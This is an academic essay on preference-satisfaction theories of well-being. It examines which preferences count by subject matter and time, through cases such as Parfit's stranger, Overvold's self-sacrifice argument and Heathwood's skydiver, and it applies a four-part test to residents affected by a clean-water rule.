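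Matters of taste seem to count against the view that satisfying a preference benefits someone only if what they want is worthwhile. If a woman wants her kitchen painted blue rather than green, she is slightly better off with blue, though neither colour is worthier. But she will see the walls every day, so a hedonist can say she benefits only from the pleasure of looking at them. Suppose instead that she wants the inside of a sealed wall cavity to be blue, for no further reason, and will never see it or think about it again. Few people would say she is better off if the builder happens to use blue.

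The scientist who feels nothing, but cares about a problem and solves it, also has a satisfied preference without pleasure, and she does seem to benefit. The obvious difference is that her problem is worth solving. So once pleasure is out of the picture, multiplying gives plausible results in both cases, and pleasure can go back in as a separate good:

$$B = \text{pleasure} + (p \times w).$$

On this theory, Ajay benefits from his drink and the amateur benefits from the astronomy, but the monk and the icicle man do not benefit. The theory is pluralist about well-being as a whole and hybrid about one part of it. It makes preference a component of every benefit except pleasure, and of pleasure too if the attitude theory is true.

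Wall and Sobel would object that it is arbitrary to say that people benefit from sensations they like for no reason but not from states of the world they want for no reason. One could reply, based on the sealed wall example, that a sensation is at least part of the person's own life. But then the woman's preference about the wall may fail to count because it has so little to do with her, not because blue paint is worthless.

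## Which preferences count: subject matter and time

The sealed wall example suggests that a preference may not count if its object has too little to do with the person who has it. In Parfit's best-known example, he meets a stranger who has what everyone believes is a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If every satisfied preference is a benefit, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit found this implausible, and so do most philosophers, though a few accept it.

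Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, distinguishes this difficulty from the one about counting grass. A sick stranger's recovery and the end of a distant war are worthwhile things to want, but they don't seem to be good for the person who wants them. Requiring preferences to have worthwhile objects therefore doesn't help. Nor does requiring them to be informed, because someone who knew all about the stranger's illness might want the recovery even more.

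### Overvold's argument from self-sacrifice

A similar problem arises when people prefer someone else's good to their own. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, discusses a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he ends his life in a way that looks like an accident. The sons finish their education and live happily. It seems obvious that the father gave up his own good for theirs. But Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, from which the example comes, argues that preference theories can't allow for this:

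1. An act is self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, informed, and worse for the agent than some alternative.
2. If an act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants to do.
3. If it is also informed, it is what the agent most wants to do with the facts in view.
4. On a preference theory, what an agent most wants to do with the facts in view is best for them.
5. So, on a preference theory, no act is self-sacrifice.

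One objection to premise 2 is that people often act from duty rather than because they want to. Overvold replies that he uses "want" to cover any motive, including a sense of duty.

Heathwood rejects premise 4. The premise is true of a theory that ranks whole lives by the person's preference, but not of a summative theory, because the preferred life may have the lower total. Suppose the father's wish for his sons gives him 60 units, even though it comes true after his death. If he had lived, he would have had 500 units of satisfied desires over the following decades, less 150 for his regret about college. He has then chosen a life worth 60 to him over one worth 350. A person can make that choice knowing all this, because people don't always care now about what they know they will want later.

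In another of Heathwood's cases, Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but she spends the evening volunteering at a soup kitchen because she thinks she ought to. If she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than she wants to be at the disco, she seems to get more of what she wants by staying. Heathwood replies that we also have to ask what she would have wanted at the disco. Suppose that at the soup kitchen her desire to be there has a strength of 6 and her desire to be dancing a strength of 5, for a total of +1. At the disco, her desire to go on dancing would have had a strength of 9, and her desire to be at the soup kitchen would have faded to 3, for a total of +6. By staying, she gives up 5 units. If the disco would have left her desires unchanged, she is better off at the soup kitchen, but Heathwood thinks it is then much less clear that she is sacrificing anything.

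### Four restrictions

Although the summative reply makes self-sacrifice possible, it does nothing about the stranger on the train, whose recovery still adds to Parfit's total. Overvold's own solution was meant to make room for self-sacrifice, but it excludes the stranger too. He proposed to count only preferences for outcomes that logically require the person's existence at the time. If $O_t$ means that the outcome obtains at time $t$, and $E_t$ that the person exists then, the outcome matters only if

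$$\Box\,(O_t \rightarrow E_t),$$

where the box means "necessarily". A stranger can recover, and sons can go to college, whether or not the person who wants this is alive.

Overvold's restriction excludes too much. Some people care as much about their team winning as about anything in their own lives, and a fan who sees his team win seems better off. But the team could have won without him, so the restriction excludes his desire for the win. Overvold can say that the fan benefits from his own happiness at the result, which does require his existence, but then the benefit depends on a desire to be happy rather than on the fan's desire for the team to win. The restriction also fails to exclude some desires that it should. As Barrett points out, "that I do my duty" can't be true unless I exist, so someone who ruins himself out of duty may still count as having acted in his own interest.

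Another approach requires the person to be aware of getting what they want. Heathwood has defended this, and Forrester does so in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023). It explains why Parfit gains nothing from a recovery he never hears about, and it lets the fan benefit as soon as he knows the result. But it also implies that a woman whose husband has an affair is no worse off if she never finds out and it never affects her experience. Many preference theorists reject hedonism because of cases like hers. Awareness also may not be enough in the stranger's case. Suppose Parfit goes on wanting the recovery for years and then learns of it. Barrett thinks that getting what he wanted still doesn't in itself make him better off. Heathwood finds a benefit more plausible in this version, but Parfit would presumably be pleased by the news, and the pleasure may explain why.

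Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, restricts the theory by the kind of wanting rather than by its object. Suppose a man longs for a walk in the country but goes with a sinking heart to comfort a depressed acquaintance. He wants to go in the behavioural sense, meaning that he is disposed to go, but he isn't genuinely attracted to the visit. Heathwood thinks only genuine attraction matters to well-being. On this view, Overvold's argument depends on an ambiguity in "wants". If the word covers every motive, as it must for premise 2 to be true, premise 4 is false.

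Heathwood's example of a small sacrifice is giving up the last slice of pizza. You badly want it but let your friend have it by saying you're full, and you never wish you had chosen differently. If the thought of eating the slice attracts you with a strength of 7 and the thought of your friend eating it attracts you with a strength of 2, giving it away scores 2 − 7 = −5 and eating it scores 7 − 2 = +5. If you were delighted to see your friend enjoy it and would have felt guilty eating it yourself, giving it away could score higher. Heathwood rightly accepts this, because generosity isn't always a sacrifice.

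The same distinction helps with a smoker who spends a month resisting constant cravings. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but it is a bad month for him. It also helps with Lois, who overhears someone in a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She now wants not to be eaten by one, and she would pay more to prevent it than to get almost anything else she wants that day. If her choices measured the strength of her desire, she would have gained an enormous benefit by overhearing the remark. But she knows it can't happen and feels nothing about it, so Heathwood can say she gains nothing.

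The restriction implies that a being with goals but no attraction to anything gains nothing by achieving them. That seems right for a chess computer that wins a game, but less clearly right for the scientist who has no feelings yet cares about a problem and sees the point of solving it. The restriction also does not help with the stranger, because Parfit, out of sympathy, may find the stranger's recovery genuinely attractive. Heathwood says that this case needs a separate solution.

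Philosophers normally describe a desire by its outcome and its strength. Barrett adds a target, the person for whose sake one wants the outcome. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the outcome and the strength of his desire may be the same either way. On this view, something is good for a person to the extent that they want it for their own sake. The father who died for his sons wanted their education for their sake, and Parfit wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so neither man benefits when his desire is fulfilled. A parent usually wants a child to flourish for the child's sake and their own, and so can benefit when the child does.

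This may sound circular if wanting something for my own sake means wanting it because it is good for me. Barrett replies that the target of a desire is a psychological fact, and that people can want things for someone's sake without thinking that those things will raise that person's well-being. A parent might tell a happy but wicked grown child, "I want you to be a good person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." This reply is reasonable, but the theory will give little help to anyone who can tell whether a desire is for their own sake only by asking whether its object would benefit them.

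| Restriction | Stranger recovers | Fan's team wins | Undiscovered affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome requires one's own existence | No benefit | No benefit | Harm, if she wants to *have* a faithful husband |
| Awareness | No benefit unless he learns of it | Benefit once he knows | No harm |
| Genuine attraction | Benefit, if it really appeals to him | Benefit | Harm |
| Wanted for one's own sake | No benefit | Benefit, if he wants it for himself | Harm |

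Barrett's restriction does best on these cases, but many fans have never asked for whose sake they want their team to win. Suppose also that a woman campaigns for twenty years to end a war, entirely for the sake of its victims. When it ends, she seems to have got something that matters to her own life, as Heathwood's view allows and Barrett's apparently doesn't. Barrett does find it plausible that someone who feels a deep connection with the stranger on the train, and wants the recovery for their own sake, would benefit from it. The campaigner seems to differ from Parfit in how far she has made the outcome a concern of her own. Since people can do this to different degrees, it may be a mistake to look for a sharp line between preferences that count and preferences that don't.

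### The abandoned wish to skydive

In Parfit's original story, he may have stopped caring about the stranger long before the recovery. That raises a different question: whether satisfying a preference can benefit someone who no longer has it. Heathwood describes a person who wants for years to go skydiving on her fortieth birthday. As the day approaches, her interests change, and she becomes strongly averse to skydiving. It seems better for her not to jump, at least if she won't regret it later.

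A theory that counted all her past desires could easily give the opposite answer. Suppose she wanted to jump with a strength of 6 every day for ten years, but on her birthday she dreads it with a strength of 9. Adding up the days would give 21,900 units in favour of jumping and 9 against, so her past desires would outweigh almost anything she felt on the day.

One explanation, which Heathwood traces to Parfit, is that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person may want to skydive at forty only if she still wants to then. If she has lost the desire by forty, jumping would not give her what she wanted, so her old desire gives her no interest in it. By contrast, most people who have wishes about their funerals don't intend those wishes to lapse when they die.

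But this condition probably doesn't explain why the skydiver shouldn't jump. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan. By thirty he has no interest in it either way, and his company sends him there for two years. Living in Japan doesn't seem to benefit him in itself, even if his earlier wish was unconditional. People can have such wishes. Choo, for example, wants to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he still wants to then.

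### Rules about time

R. M. Hare proposed that we count only "now-for-now and then-for-then preferences", meaning preferences about what happens at the time we have them. The skydiver's wish at thirty was a now-for-then preference, so it doesn't count. The concurrence requirement, on which a person must still want the thing when they have it, gives the same result. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) uses this requirement, instead of Sidgwick's appeal to better information, to deal with "Dead Sea apples", Sidgwick's term for things that we stop wanting as soon as we get them.

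Both rules also exclude preferences about the past. Suppose the skydiver would regret for years not having jumped. Heathwood suggests that it might then be in her interest to force herself to jump, for the sake of the desires she will have later. Choo's example is Helen, who sang karaoke for fun as a student and didn't care how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her, even if she never finds out.

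If Helen benefits, it is hard to say when. Dorsey holds that people benefit when they have the desire. This follows from a version of the resonance requirement on which nothing can be good for a person at a time when they don't want it. So Helen benefits at fifty. But when a desire is about the future, the benefit comes before the event that fulfills it. Gary's move at thirty makes his life better at twenty-one, when he still wanted to go. Donald Bruckner defends this by pointing out that later events can change what an earlier event was, as a shooting becomes a killing only if the victim dies.

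The comparison doesn't make backdated benefits much more plausible. A woman who wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and will be, hasn't got what she wants yet, even if it is already true that she will get it. Choo adds that if a future fact were enough to satisfy her desire now, we could ask why a future desire wouldn't be enough too, in which case her desire would be satisfied in 1999, before she had formed it.

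Lin proposes an asymmetric rule, on which a person benefits from a desire about the past when they have the desire, and from a desire about the future when its object comes about. In both cases the benefit comes at the later time. Lin argues that nobody can receive a benefit before all the conditions for it are met, just as an academic whose tenure application will succeed next month doesn't have tenure yet. This rule avoids backdating, but it implies that Gary benefits at thirty from something he no longer cares about. Anyone who accepts a preference theory to avoid an alienated conception of a person's good should find this hard to accept.

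Forcehimes objects in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* that Lin's rule has implausible implications about the size of benefits. Such a problem might arise if a man briefly wishes at twenty to own a house, then owns one from thirty to eighty without caring about it. The rule places the benefit in those fifty years, but it isn't clear whether owning the house for longer should make the benefit larger.

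Choo combines Dorsey's principle with Lin's, so that a person benefits from something at a time only if they want it then and it has already come about. Helen meets both conditions at fifty, but Gary never does.

| Rule | Gary: wanted before, not at the time | Helen: wanted only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hare's rule, or concurrence | No benefit | No benefit |
| Dorsey | Benefit at twenty-one | Benefit at fifty |
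| Lin | Benefit at thirty | Benefit at fifty |
| Choo | No benefit | Benefit at fifty |

All these rules except Dorsey's and Lin's give the right answer about Gary, so the choice between concurrence and Choo's rule depends on Helen. Choo argues that distance in time shouldn't matter if distance in space doesn't. If a man's wife is unfaithful to him on the moon, that is bad for him in Singapore. Ben Bradley replies that we say people are well off at certain times but not at certain places, so time may matter even if space doesn't. The intuition about Helen is also weaker than the one about Gary. If past-directed wishes count, a person can apparently gain by forming new ones about things that have already gone well. Restricting the theory to genuine attraction would exclude most of these wishes, because they would be as idle as Lois's wish about the dinosaur. If Helen really cares how she sang,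 it isn't absurd to say she is slightly better off for having sung well.

### The addictive drug

None of these timing rules excludes a preference that someone creates in order to satisfy it. Parfit imagines injecting a person with a drug that makes them wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and supplying as much of the drug as they need. The injections, their after-effects and the desire itself are neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire would become extremely painful if it went unsatisfied for more than an hour.

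If the morning desire has a strength of 9, it adds 131,400 units over forty years. If the person also wishes every day, with a strength of 5, not to be an addict, that subtracts 73,000 and leaves a gain of 58,400. So the summative theory seems to imply that Parfit has done this person a great favour. It counts the desires an injection would create for the same reason that it counted the ones Alice would have had at the disco.

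Parfit concluded that we should count only global preferences, those about life as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the drug, however many satisfied desires the addiction would bring. But this brings back Overvold's problem, because the father preferred the life in which he died for his sons. Heathwood sees the two cases as a dilemma for preference theories. The whole-life view also has trouble with animals and with people who never think about their lives as a whole. Global preferences can also change. If a woman ranks one life above another at twenty and reverses the order at fifty, the theory implies that a whole life is better or worse relative to a date. Heathwood thinks this makes no more sense than asking how long a life was relative to a date.

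Another proposal is to count only desires that the person wants to have. This excludes the addict's craving, but it also excludes every desire of someone who never reflects on what they want.

Genuine attraction gives a better answer. If the addict takes the drug each morning with no enthusiasm, like the man who turns on radios, the injections do him no good. But if, contrary to Parfit's description, he looks forward to the drug and loves how it makes him feel, Heathwood says that he benefits, since the drug costs him nothing and interferes with nothing he cares about. It is more like a new food or hobby than an ordinary addiction. This seems right for the hobby, and it shows that we can't simply refuse to count preferences that a project creates. For example, a child who learns the violin and comes to love it had no earlier wish that the lessons satisfied.

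### When a project changes what someone values

A project that replaces preferences a person values is harder to judge. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. Banking would change his values. As an artist he would hate to lose his love of art, but as a banker he would be glad of the change. Voorhoeve stipulates that nobody deceives or coerces Paul, and that he isn't adapting to a lack of options.

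Voorhoeve measures Paul's preferences on a scale from 0, for the worst combination of circumstances and values he can imagine, to 1, for the best. With an artist's preferences, Paul scores his present life at 0.8 and the life of a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3. With a banker's preferences, he would score the banker's life at 1.

| | Struggling artist | Successful banker | Change |
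|---|---|---|---|
| Each life by the preferences he has in it | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Both lives by his present preferences | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Suppose Paul is an artist who could become a banker. If we judge each life by the preferences he would have in it, we ignore how much he now cares about remaining the kind of person he is. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, we hold the banker to values he has given up. Averaging his preferences over time doesn't help much. If he spends thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker, his old preferences could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would be good for him as a banker, even though he no longer sees any value in them.

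The gain of 0.2 gives limited information because each scale is fixed by the best and worst that Paul can imagine with those preferences. A score of 1 doesn't show that the banker wants his life more strongly than the artist wants his. A summative theorist would instead compare the strengths of the desires in the two lives. But the conflict would remain, since Paul may have more satisfied desires as a banker and still be horrified by the prospect of becoming one.

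Voorhoeve concludes that a public standard of welfare should rely on a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, including the conditions that help them keep or develop the values they want. Changing desires had instead led Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, to give up the desire theory for the view that an event is good for someone according to the total gratification it brings them. Preference theorists can resist both conclusions by saying that Paul's present wish gives him a strong reason not to become a banker, even if he would be better off as one. People do sometimes give up well-being for an ideal, as Overvold insisted.

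### What "continuing" should require

The cases of Gary and the skydiver support requiring a preference to last until its object comes about. They don't support requiring it to have begun beforehand, since a person can benefit from a song they had never heard of. Nor must it be constantly in mind, or even unbroken. Someone who wants a garden, loses interest during an illness, and wants it again when it is ready has everything the requirement should ask for. Writing $t$ for the time of the benefit, an outcome benefits a person at $t$ through their preference only if

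- the person favours it at $t$, and
- it has come about by $t$.

This is Choo's rule. A theorist who doubts that Helen benefits can also require that the outcome still be going on at $t$, which turns the rule into concurrence. The choice between the two seldom affects practical decisions, because most projects aim at things that people will want while they have them.

One drawback of the requirement is that achieving a lifelong ambition does not in itself benefit a person who abandoned it a week earlier. Another is that Paul's wish to remain devoted to art can never be frustrated, because he would presumably lose the wish if he lost his devotion. As with adaptive preferences, a theorist who wants to explain what is bad about such a change has to compare the two lives or appeal to something other than preference.

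The requirement also implies that we can't benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes. Suppose a woman asks to be buried beside her sister, but her children scatter her ashes at sea. She has no preferences when they do it, so they haven't made her life go worse. Dorsey's rule would allow her to have been harmed earlier, while she still had the wish, but then she would have been worse off in her sixties because of what her children did after she died in her eighties. The undiscovered affair is different because the deceived wife still wants her husband to be faithful during the affair.

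Most people think the children did something wrong, and the requirement is consistent with this. They may have broken a promise or failed to show their mother the loyalty they owed her. Dorsey explains our reasons to respect the wishes of the dead by friendship, not well-being. The father who died for his sons is in the same position as the mother. His eldest son starts college four years after the father's death, so the father doesn't benefit from it, and his sacrifice is even greater than the earlier figures suggested.

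## When a project benefits someone

Rules about timing and subject matter narrow down which preferences can affect a person's well-being. Together with the demand for informed approval, they suggest a test of whether a particular project benefits a particular person. Let $x$ be what happens if the project goes ahead and $y$ what happens if it doesn't. According to the test, the project benefits a person if and only if

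1. they actually prefer $x$ to $y$, at the latest by the time $x$ comes about;
2. they have not lost that preference by then;
3. the difference between $x$ and $y$ concerns their own life; and
4. they would approve of $x$ over $y$ if they were informed.

Someone can fail condition 1 alone, because a person who never had the preference hasn't lost it. "If and only if" means that each condition is necessary and that the four together are sufficient. The first claim would be false if someone could benefit while failing one of the conditions, and the second would be false if someone could meet all four and be no better off.

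### Five residents and a river

Suppose a factory discharges a tasteless solvent into the river that supplies a town's tap water, and the solvent slightly raises the risk of kidney disease. A clean-water rule would ban the discharge and make the water company switch to a new disinfectant. The rule would take effect in three years.

Alan drinks the tap water and wants the solvent out of it. He still wants this when the rule takes effect, and learning more wouldn't change his mind. Brenda drinks the same water but has never heard of the solvent. She has no preference between the old supply and the new one, though she would approve of the rule if she knew about the risk. Carl has his own well, and wanted a clean river so that he could swim in it. By the time it is clean he has lost interest, but he would want to swim again if he vividly remembered what it was like. Diane gets her water from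 a spring, and wants the rule only for the sake of people in the town. Ed likes the new tap water and doesn't know that the disinfectant is giving him rashes. His kidneys would have been fine with the old water, so he would choose it if he knew all the facts.

| Resident | Prefers the outcome | Hasn't lost the preference | Own life | Informed approval | Verdict of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
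| Alan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Benefit |
| Brenda | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No benefit |
| Carl | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No benefit |
| Diane | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No benefit |
| Ed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No benefit |

The test seems right about Carl, who will never swim in the river, and about Diane, who supports the rule out of generosity. The test also seems right that Ed doesn't benefit, but most people would add that the rule has made him worse off. A matching test for harm wouldn't imply this, because Ed doesn't actually prefer the old water. The test seems wrong about Brenda, since the rule may save her kidneys.

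### Adler and Posner's restricted theory

The test resembles an account of well-being that the law professors Matthew Adler and Eric Posner developed to defend cost-benefit analysis, in which government agencies measure a project's effects in money. *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler and Posner 1999) rejects the view that governments should maximise the satisfaction of unrestricted preferences. *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?* (Hoffman and O'Shea 2002) describes Adler and Posner's alternative as a restricted desire-based theory. On this theory, well-being must partly reflect what a person chooses and desires, but satisfying some desires does not benefit the person who has them. Someone might prefer a project "for all manner of reasons, including but not limited to her welfare".

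This makes desire part of well-being, but it doesn't clearly commit Adler and Posner to condition 1, that a person benefits from a project only if they actually prefer its outcome. Their defence of cost-benefit analysis also doesn't depend on their own theory. In their introduction, they present the method as a decision procedure, not a moral standard, and say that it is compatible with theories on which pleasure and objective values contribute to welfare.

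A year later, *Implementing Cost-Benefit Analysis When Preferences Are Distorted* (Adler and Posner 2000) listed four types of preference that people usually regard as distorted. The four-part test excludes only two of them.

| Distorted preference | Condition it fails | Adler and Posner's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | Usually "own life" | Ignore it |
| Uninformed | Informed approval | Construct the informed preference |
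| Adaptive | None | Construct a non-adaptive preference |
| Objectively bad | None | Discount it |

They define a distorted preference as one whose satisfaction does not enhance the person's well-being. Calling a preference distorted therefore doesn't explain why satisfying it brings no benefit. For objectively bad preferences, the explanation must come from a standard outside the person's preferences, as it does in a hybrid theory.

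Adler and Posner leave out disinterested preferences because, they argue, promoting well-being would have less moral force if well-being included events that people favour on moral grounds but don't see as improving their own situation. *Regulatory tool*, a 2007 review of their book *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* in Issues in Science and Technology, illustrates the consequence. A person who wants Alaska's coast to stay pristine but will probably never go there might count for less than an Alaskan who wants a job in the oil industry. Diane is in the same position as the person who will probably never visit the coast.

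According to Hoffman and O'Shea, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give weight to any actual preference because they think it reflects the person's actual well-being. Kaplow and Shavell's view implies that the rule benefits Diane. Another legal scholar, Howard Chang, leaves out "external" preferences, which concern what other people get. He thinks that counting a racist's preference that another group do badly, for example, would deny people equal concern and respect. That is a good reason for a government to ignore the preference, but it doesn't settle whether satisfying it would benefit the racist.

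Hoffman and O'Shea also mention people who prefer, for moral reasons, not to come across pornography. Chang would count this preference, while Adler and Posner probably wouldn't. The preference meets the "own life" condition because it concerns what these people themselves see, so the condition is not quite the same as Adler and Posner's restriction. It is hard to believe that a person gains nothing from being spared a sight she hates just because her objection is moral.

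### Sumner's authentic happiness

In *Welfare Polls* (2006), Adler cites his book with Posner for the claim that well-being is not just a matter of mental states. He adds that making people more satisfied with their lives is the same as making them better off only if they perceive and value their achievements accurately. The philosopher Wayne Sumner is also concerned about accuracy but ties well-being more closely to experience. As Petersen explains in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008), Sumner holds that welfare is authentic happiness. On this view, something can make a person better off only if it enters their experience, and the person must also endorse the conditions of their life in an informed and autonomous way.

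Like the four-part test, Sumner's theory starts from an attitude the person actually has and uses information to check it. A person is well enough informed when nothing more they could learn would change how they evaluate their life. Kagan's deceived businessman is not well enough informed if learning the truth would make him decide that his life had gone badly. But he might say that he was cheated and his life was great anyway. Sumner accepts this answer too, because how we react to such news "is surely up to us".

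The autonomy requirement covers adaptive preferences, which the four-part test misses. Sumner doubts the satisfaction that hopeless beggars and dominated housewives report. They needn't lack information, but indoctrination or exploitation may have lowered their standards. They have "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". If the rule pleases a resident only because her family taught her never to expect anything better than safe water, Sumner would hesitate to take her satisfaction at face value. This seems too strict about the water, as it would about the garden of the woman who had to stay at home.

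Small children and animals can't meet the requirements of information or autonomy, so Sumner applies these only to those who can. A baby's enjoyment counts without meeting them. His theory is therefore a milder version of the kind Lin criticises, because some of a child's pleasures could stop counting once the child can be misinformed about them.

Petersen's main counterexample concerns harm. A stranger points a gun at your head, says he will kill you after counting to ten, then counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy. You have never felt worse, but your terror rested on a false belief, so Sumner's theory seems to imply that those ten seconds were not bad for you. Petersen rightly finds this hard to accept. The natural fix is to require information only for favourable attitudes, and to count fear and pain as bad for you whatever their cause. Ed's case requires the same change, because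 his rashes itch whether or not he knows what causes them.

Petersen also objects to combining the theory with Sumner's view that only welfare matters morally. Suppose the town could either make the water slightly better for one informed resident or delight another with a worthless additive that she believes will keep her young. If only authentic happiness counts, the second resident's delight has no moral weight. A critic of Sumner can think her delight matters, even if the town should still choose the cleaner water.

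### Benefits that nobody notices

Brenda's case is a counterexample to the claim that someone must have an actual preference to benefit from a project. Suppose 15 in every 1,000 residents would get kidney disease without the rule, and 10 would with it. In a town of 10,000, the rule spares 50 people. Brenda is one of them, so she has surely benefited, even though she has no preference about the solvent and no one, including her, will ever know she was spared.

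A preference theorist can reply that Brenda does have a relevant preference, to be healthy. She sees a doctor when she is ill, and a diagnosis of kidney disease would horrify her. The rule leads to what she prefers, even though she doesn't know it. On this reply, the test should be whether the project's effects include anything she prefers, not whether she prefers clean water.

The reply works for Brenda, but theorists have to be careful about how general a preference they attribute to people. If they said that everyone prefers whatever is good for them, condition 1 would exclude nothing, and a list theorist could accept it. The preference must be for something we can describe without mentioning well-being, and there must be evidence that the person has that preference. A preference for health meets both requirements for most adults.

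Appealing to health also changes the verdict on Alan, whose benefit seemed obvious. He wants the solvent out of his water because he is worried about his kidneys, so his desire is instrumental, like the skier's desire for snow. Even without the rule, 9,850 residents would never have got kidney disease. If Alan is one of them, he gains only peace of mind. An agency can't tell in advance who the 50 are, so it has reason to value the lower risk for everyone. But the test doesn't distinguish between improving someone's prospects and improving their life.

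Some writers would explain Brenda's benefit without mentioning preference. Philosophy, et cetera's *Confusing Welfare and Happiness* (2009) quotes and criticises the view that health, like money and fame, is only a means to positive experience. On that view, the rule benefits Brenda by sparing her years of discomfort and worry. To separate the two explanations, suppose the solvent also leaves tiny marks on people's kidneys that never cause symptoms and no doctor will ever find. Hedonists and Sumner will say that the marks don't affect Brenda's well-being. A preference theorist must say that they do if she wants unblemished kidneys for their own sake. Few people want that, and it would be odd to think that someone who did was much better off for having them. Most of the value of health seems to lie in what it lets people feel and do.

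Not everyone who benefits from the rule has a preference for health. A girl born on the day it takes effect has none, and if the rule works she may grow up without thinking about her kidneys. But suppose that without the rule she would have fallen ill at forty and hated it. Her hatred of the illness would have been an ordinary attitude based on experience, not the attitude of an ideally informed self. Because of the rule, she never has that attitude. Her benefit is explained by an attitude towards what the project prevented, but the test covers only attitudes towards the project's outcome.

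### The man who wants only to be badly off

The four conditions aren't sufficient if someone can meet them all without benefiting. Suppose Martin's only desire is to be badly off. If a project would leave him badly off, he wants it for that reason. He doesn't change his mind, the desire clearly concerns his own life, and no fact would make him stop wanting the project. The test therefore implies that the project benefits him.

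The difficulty is more serious on the actual-preference theory, as Ben Bradley's paradox shows. Let $s$ be the strength of Martin's desire, and say that he is badly off if his well-being is below zero.

1. Suppose Martin is badly off.
2. Then his desire to be badly off is satisfied.
3. Since he has no other desires, his well-being is $+s$, which is above zero.
4. So he is not badly off, which contradicts step 1.
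5. Suppose instead that he is not badly off.
6. Then his only desire is frustrated, and his well-being is $-s$.
7. So he is badly off, which contradicts step 5.

The theory therefore can't give him any level of well-being. This can also happen to someone who wants other things. Let $b$ be the balance of all his other satisfied and frustrated desires. His total well-being is then

$$
W=\begin{cases} b+s & \text{if } W<0,\\ b-s & \text{if } W\ge 0.\end{cases}
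$$

Suppose $s$ is 10. If $b$ is 15, Martin's well-being is +5, so he is well off and doesn't get his wish. If $b$ is −15, his well-being is −5, so he is badly off and gets his wish. If $b$ is 4, the formula gives 14 if he is badly off and −6 if he isn't, so each result contradicts its assumption. The paradox arises whenever $b$ is at least $-s$ but less than $s$.

The opposite wish, which an ordinary person could have, causes a related problem. Suppose a cheerful woman wants, with a strength of 10, to be well off, meaning that her total is above zero, and her other desires contribute 4. If she is well off, her wish is satisfied and her total is 14. If she isn't, her wish is frustrated and her total is −6. Both answers are consistent, so the theory doesn't determine which is true.

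The best remedy is to leave out desires about one's own level of well-being. There is reason to do this even apart from Martin's case, because we can't calculate well-being from satisfied desires until we know which desires are satisfied, and we can't know this about a desire whose satisfaction depends on the total. The cheerful woman loses nothing that matters, because the other things she wants still count. Martin's wish doesn't count, so if he has no other desires, his well-being is zero, which means he isn't badly off and doesn't get what he wants.

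This remedy doesn't help with people who want particular bad things. Suppose Martin wants to go on drinking tainted water as a penance. His preference creates no paradox, but the test implies that the rule's defeat would benefit him, because he steadily and knowingly prefers the old water and the kidneys it damages are his own. Adler and Posner could exclude his preference as a moral one. Barrett's restriction seems better, since it excludes the preference unless Martin wants the water for his own sake, and a man who is punishing himself usually doesn't. Condition 3 should therefore cover for whose sake someone wants a thing, as well as whose life it affects. This still doesn't exclude the preference of a penitent who wants to suffer for his own sake because he thinks suffering will purify him. The most a theorist can say about him is that his pain is bad for him, however much he values what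 he thinks it will achieve.

### Filtering and replacing preferences

In the four-part test, informed approval removes some of a person's actual preferences and adds none. The informed-preference theory instead replaces a person's actual preferences with those they would have if informed. Three of the residents illustrate the difference.

| Resident | Actually prefers | Would prefer if informed | Filter | Replacement |
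|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | New water | New water | New water is better | New water is better |
| Brenda | Neither | New water | No verdict | New water is better |
| Ed | New water | Old water | No verdict | Old water is better |

Replacement gives the right answer in all three cases, while the filter seems to provide no basis for an answer in two of them. Leiter Reports (2004) gives another example of this problem. John goes to graduate school to become a professional philosopher and finds out too late that he isn't good enough. A filter removes his preference for philosophy, but that doesn't imply that he would have been better off doing something else.

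Sinden, Kysar and Driesen (2009), in *Cost–benefit analysis*, raise a similar problem for Adler and Posner, who proposed that agencies "launder" badly informed preferences. The reviewers ask whether agencies can defensibly remove bad preferences without considering whether to add good ones. Adler and Posner partly address this in their 2000 article, because an agency that constructs an informed preference for Brenda adds one she doesn't have. But Adler and Posner might regard the constructed preference as only a tool for estimating her well-being, which wouldn't commit them to replacement as a theory of what well-being is.

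Adler later went further. *Well-Being and Equity*, a draft by Adler, analyses well-being in terms of "extended" preferences, which rank whole lives, including other people's. For example, Alan can have a preference between living Brenda's life with the rule and living it without. Adler supposes that everyone is fully informed, fully rational and concerned only with features that affect well-being, and represents their preferences by a set $U$ of utility functions. Brenda's life is at least as good with the rule as without it just in case

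$$u(x;\text{Brenda}) \ge u(y;\text{Brenda}) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

This makes it possible to compare the well-being of different people, which agencies often need to do. But it also means that Brenda's own attitudes have no special role in determining what is good for her. If one informed person in the town would rather live her life without the rule, the inequality fails, even if Brenda would never share that preference.

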